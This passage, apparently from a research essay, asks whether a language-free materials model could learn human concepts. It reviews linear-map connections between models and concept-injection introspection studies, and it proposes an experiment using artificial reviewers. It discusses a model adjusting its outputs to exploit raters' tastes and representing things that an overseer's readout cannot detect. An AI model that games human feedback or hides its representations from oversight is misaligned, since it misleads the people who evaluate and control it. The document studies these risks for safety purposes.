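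The materials model could get more than this from four places:

1. Its scientific data contain traces of people. Blevins and Quigley's classifier could often narrow down a molecule's author from its structure alone.
2. Instructions carry human purposes. A form with a field for "longest heating time allowed" or "suitable for a teaching laboratory" passes on facts about the people who fill it in, even if the model receives only numbers.
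3. Feedback from chemists rewards whatever chemists like. If they rate recipes before trying them, the model can improve its ratings by learning their tastes. Feedback from the furnace carries much less of this.
4. Tools can supply ready-made concepts. A model that can query a search engine or a language model has access to human descriptions of everything it works on.

All four reach the model through its ordinary inputs or its training signal, so a rotation or encryption scheme that preserves the computation does not block them.

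### Reading another model's vectors through a linear map

The last of these routes may need very little training. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. They froze both networks and trained a single linear layer between them, which converted image features into vectors that GPT-J received in place of words. Training adjusted this layer until GPT-J's captions matched those written by people.

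They compared encoders with different amounts of exposure to language. CLIP had learned from images with full captions, NF-ResNet from images with category names, and BEIT from images alone. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the generated captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet and 13% with BEIT. With an untrained encoder, the figure was 0.4%.

BEIT is the closest of these to a materials model. When GPT-J named the wrong animal using BEIT's features, its answer was about as closely related to the right animal as its wrong answers with the other encoders were. BEIT's features therefore conveyed broad properties, such as being furry or living in water, but often not the category that people have a word for. They didn't help with questions about images. Given four worked examples, GPT-J scored 31.7% with BEIT's features and 37.0% with no image.

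Part of the shortfall came from BEIT's own features, since probes trained directly on them also had more trouble with fine categories than probes on the other two encoders. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT further trained on image categories, the captioning score on one test rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. Training on human-devised labels was enough to make the features much easier for a language model to use. A materials model trained to predict categories such as "toxic" or "suitable for batteries" might become easier to connect to language in the same way.

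Later systems used the same approach. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) describes linear layers in both directions between a frozen language model and a frozen vision model. *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) adds a second training objective but still connects the two with only a linear map.

A rotation key would not obstruct any of these systems. If the layer *P* works for features *v*, then *PQ*ᵀ works equally well for the rotated features *Qv*, and training can find it just as easily.

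In these experiments, GPT-J already had the human concepts, and the researchers supplied paired examples in the form of captions. A materials model with no language has neither. The results become relevant once a developer attaches the materials model to a language model, perhaps so that chemists can ask questions in plain English. The developer might still think of the materials model as restricted, but training one layer could let the combined system describe its compounds in human terms.

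### Can models report on their own states?

A model that does have human concepts might also recognise which of its internal states correspond to them. Most of the evidence comes from a method called concept injection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude models as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word such as "dust" and record its activations. Subtract the average activations for other words, which leaves a vector for that concept.
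2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought into its activations.
3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
4. Count a success only if the model reports the injection before it mentions the word, and then names the concept correctly.

The fourth step matters because adding a vector for "dust" makes a model more likely to talk about dust, and the model could then identify the concept from its own text rather than from its activations.

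At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, production models never claimed to detect one. Injecting the vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 responses suggested it had recognised the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models in the study, so newer models may succeed more often.

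Success here requires both detecting that something has changed and identifying the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested these abilities separately in two large open models, using 821 concepts. The models detected many injections but rarely named the right concept. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Some of the detections are also doubtful, because injection at one of Qwen's best layers led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

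Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that largely separate mechanisms detect an injected concept and name it. They also found that the ability to detect injections depends on how a model is trained after its initial training on text. The base version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. In another family of models, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on good answers alone did not produce it.

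| Study | Model | Detected | Detected and named | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | not separated here | about 20% | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

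The last row shows that ordinary training can hide the ability. Macar and colleagues theorized that models learn to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction the model uses to refuse requests, and detection rose sixfold.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence about how much detection there is to explain. In the small models tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a general shift towards "yes" accounted for the whole effect. Zou, Sun and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) by injecting a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asking the model which position it was. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose correctly 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result. However, the team had selected beforehand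 the concepts that worked best, and when the labels were shuffled digits, one model correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

Some evidence also suggests that models can distinguish between concepts. The experiments in *Latent Introspection* (2026) recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, out of about 3.17 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald caution that such results are hard to interpret, because injecting a concept raises its probability whether or not the model recognises it.

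### Using a state without representing it

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detection amounts to introspection in a strong sense. They added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, both models failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. The models may therefore have responded to anything unusual.

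Their more general point, which is directly relevant to the materials model, is that using a hidden state is different from representing a fact about it. Every computation in a network uses its hidden states. A network that classifies film reviews uses its representation of sentiment, for example, but nobody would call that introspection. Similarly, ordinary computer programs use the values in their memory, but only a few can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

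The fourth requirement can fail through ordinary use alone. If the materials model adjusts its recipes to suit the habits of the chemists who will rate them, it is using a model of humans, even if it has no representation of its own states. Weak evidence for introspection should therefore not reassure the developer much.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) shows how much the information Claude models use can differ from what they can report. The study measured how a small change to an activation affects the chance that the model will produce each word in its vocabulary, now or later, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts. This gives one direction per word. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

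That small share carries most of what the model can report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced part of that item's vector with the same part of another item's. When they replaced only the part made up of word directions, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. This fell to 5% when they replaced only the rest of the vector, which contained about 93% of its variance.

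The same part also mattered for silent reasoning. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model represented "spider" without writing it, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. But many tasks didn't depend on it. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named the language as French, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

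### What carries over to a model without language

The success rates do not apply to the materials model, because concept injection requires a model that can understand a question and answer it in words. Even base models, which had learned language, failed the test. Macar and colleagues found that the preference training needed a contrast between better and worse answers, but no particular subject matter. A materials model trained to prefer good recipes to bad ones might therefore conceivably learn to detect unusual internal states too, but it would have no way to report them. Lindsey notes that a system could in principle introspect without reporting it.

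Gurnee and colleagues' method would also need changes. It would show which words in its vocabulary the materials model was disposed to output, but that vocabulary consists of ingredients, temperatures and times, with no entry for "chemist" or "weekend". An overseer who found nothing related to humans in the readout would have learned little, because the model could represent such things in directions that the method can't match to a vocabulary entry.

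The separation between use and report probably carries over better. Claude's computations used the language of a passage, and in another test its line length, without depending on the reportable part. A model with no language has no reportable part in this sense, but these results give no reason to think it would be less able to use what it represents.

The central argument applies here unchanged. If someone rotated Opus 4.1's activations and the injected vectors, and converted its weights to match, the model would succeed on the same trials as before.

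### Measures that could bind the model

A measure can stop the model from relating its concepts to human ones only if it changes what the model can compute. Limiting the data does this most directly. The laboratory could train on experiments with randomly chosen conditions, like the 548 that Jia and colleagues ran, instead of on published recipes. It could take feedback only from the furnace and its instruments, restrict requests to a composition and a few physical properties, and give the model no tools. The dataset would be smaller, since most existing recipes reflect somebody's habits, and some traces of human habits would remain in the choice of what to measure.

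Deleting information inside the network also restricts the model, but only as far as the deletion succeeds, and the removal experiments showed that deletion is often incomplete.

Limits on capability are cruder. A smaller network has less room for a model of people. One that keeps no memory between requests and receives no further training can't gradually learn its users' preferences. Restricting its output to a fixed recipe format limits what it could do with such knowledge, but not what it could infer. All of these limits would probably make the model somewhat less competent or less convenient to use.

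Cryptography is still useful when the system has several parts. If a language model handles the chemists' questions and receives the materials model's activations only in strongly encrypted form, it can't learn to read them, because it is separate from the materials model and doesn't have the key. A fixed rotation would not be enough, because one trained linear layer could undo it. Even strong encryption between the parts doesn't restrict what happens within either one.

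### A test on a restricted model

Nobody seems to have tested self-mapping on a model without language. One way would be to measure how quickly feedback teaches a materials model to please people:

1. Train several materials models on published recipes: an ordinary one, a copy with a rotation key, one with a similarity penalty, and one with human-related attributes removed. Train another on simulated chemistry that contains no human habits.
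2. Write two artificial reviewers. One gives higher ratings to recipes with round temperatures and overnight heating. The other follows an arbitrary rule, such as favouring temperatures that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Neither preference should affect whether a recipe works.
3. Train a fresh copy of each model on each reviewer's ratings, and count how many ratings it needs before it reliably exploits the preference.
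4. Repeat this with new reviewers whose habits resemble those of real chemists in other ways.

The arbitrary reviewer is a control, since any capable network can learn a simple rule from feedback. Suppose the ordinary model needs 50 ratings to learn the human-like reviewer's rule and 500 to learn the arbitrary one, while the model trained on simulated chemistry needs 500 for each. The ordinary model must then have started with usable knowledge of human habits. This inference requires the two rules to be equally hard for a network without that knowledge, which the simulated-chemistry model would test.

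With plain gradient descent, the rotated copy should need the same number of ratings as the ordinary model, apart from rounding error. A different number would mean the developer had converted the weights incorrectly. The penalised model is harder to predict. If it also needed 50 ratings, the penalty would have changed the arrangement but not what the model could do with it. If removal raised the number to 500 and the recipes still worked in the furnace, removal would have met the first and fourth requirements for this one kind of habit.

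To confirm the explanation, the researchers could find the directions that distinguish habitual recipes from others, delete them from the ordinary model before the ratings begin, and see whether the head start disappears. They should also run the outsider's attacks on the same frozen models. If a rotated copy resisted those attacks but pleased the human-like reviewer as quickly as the original did, a single experiment would show that hiding a code from others and restricting the model that uses it are separate problems.
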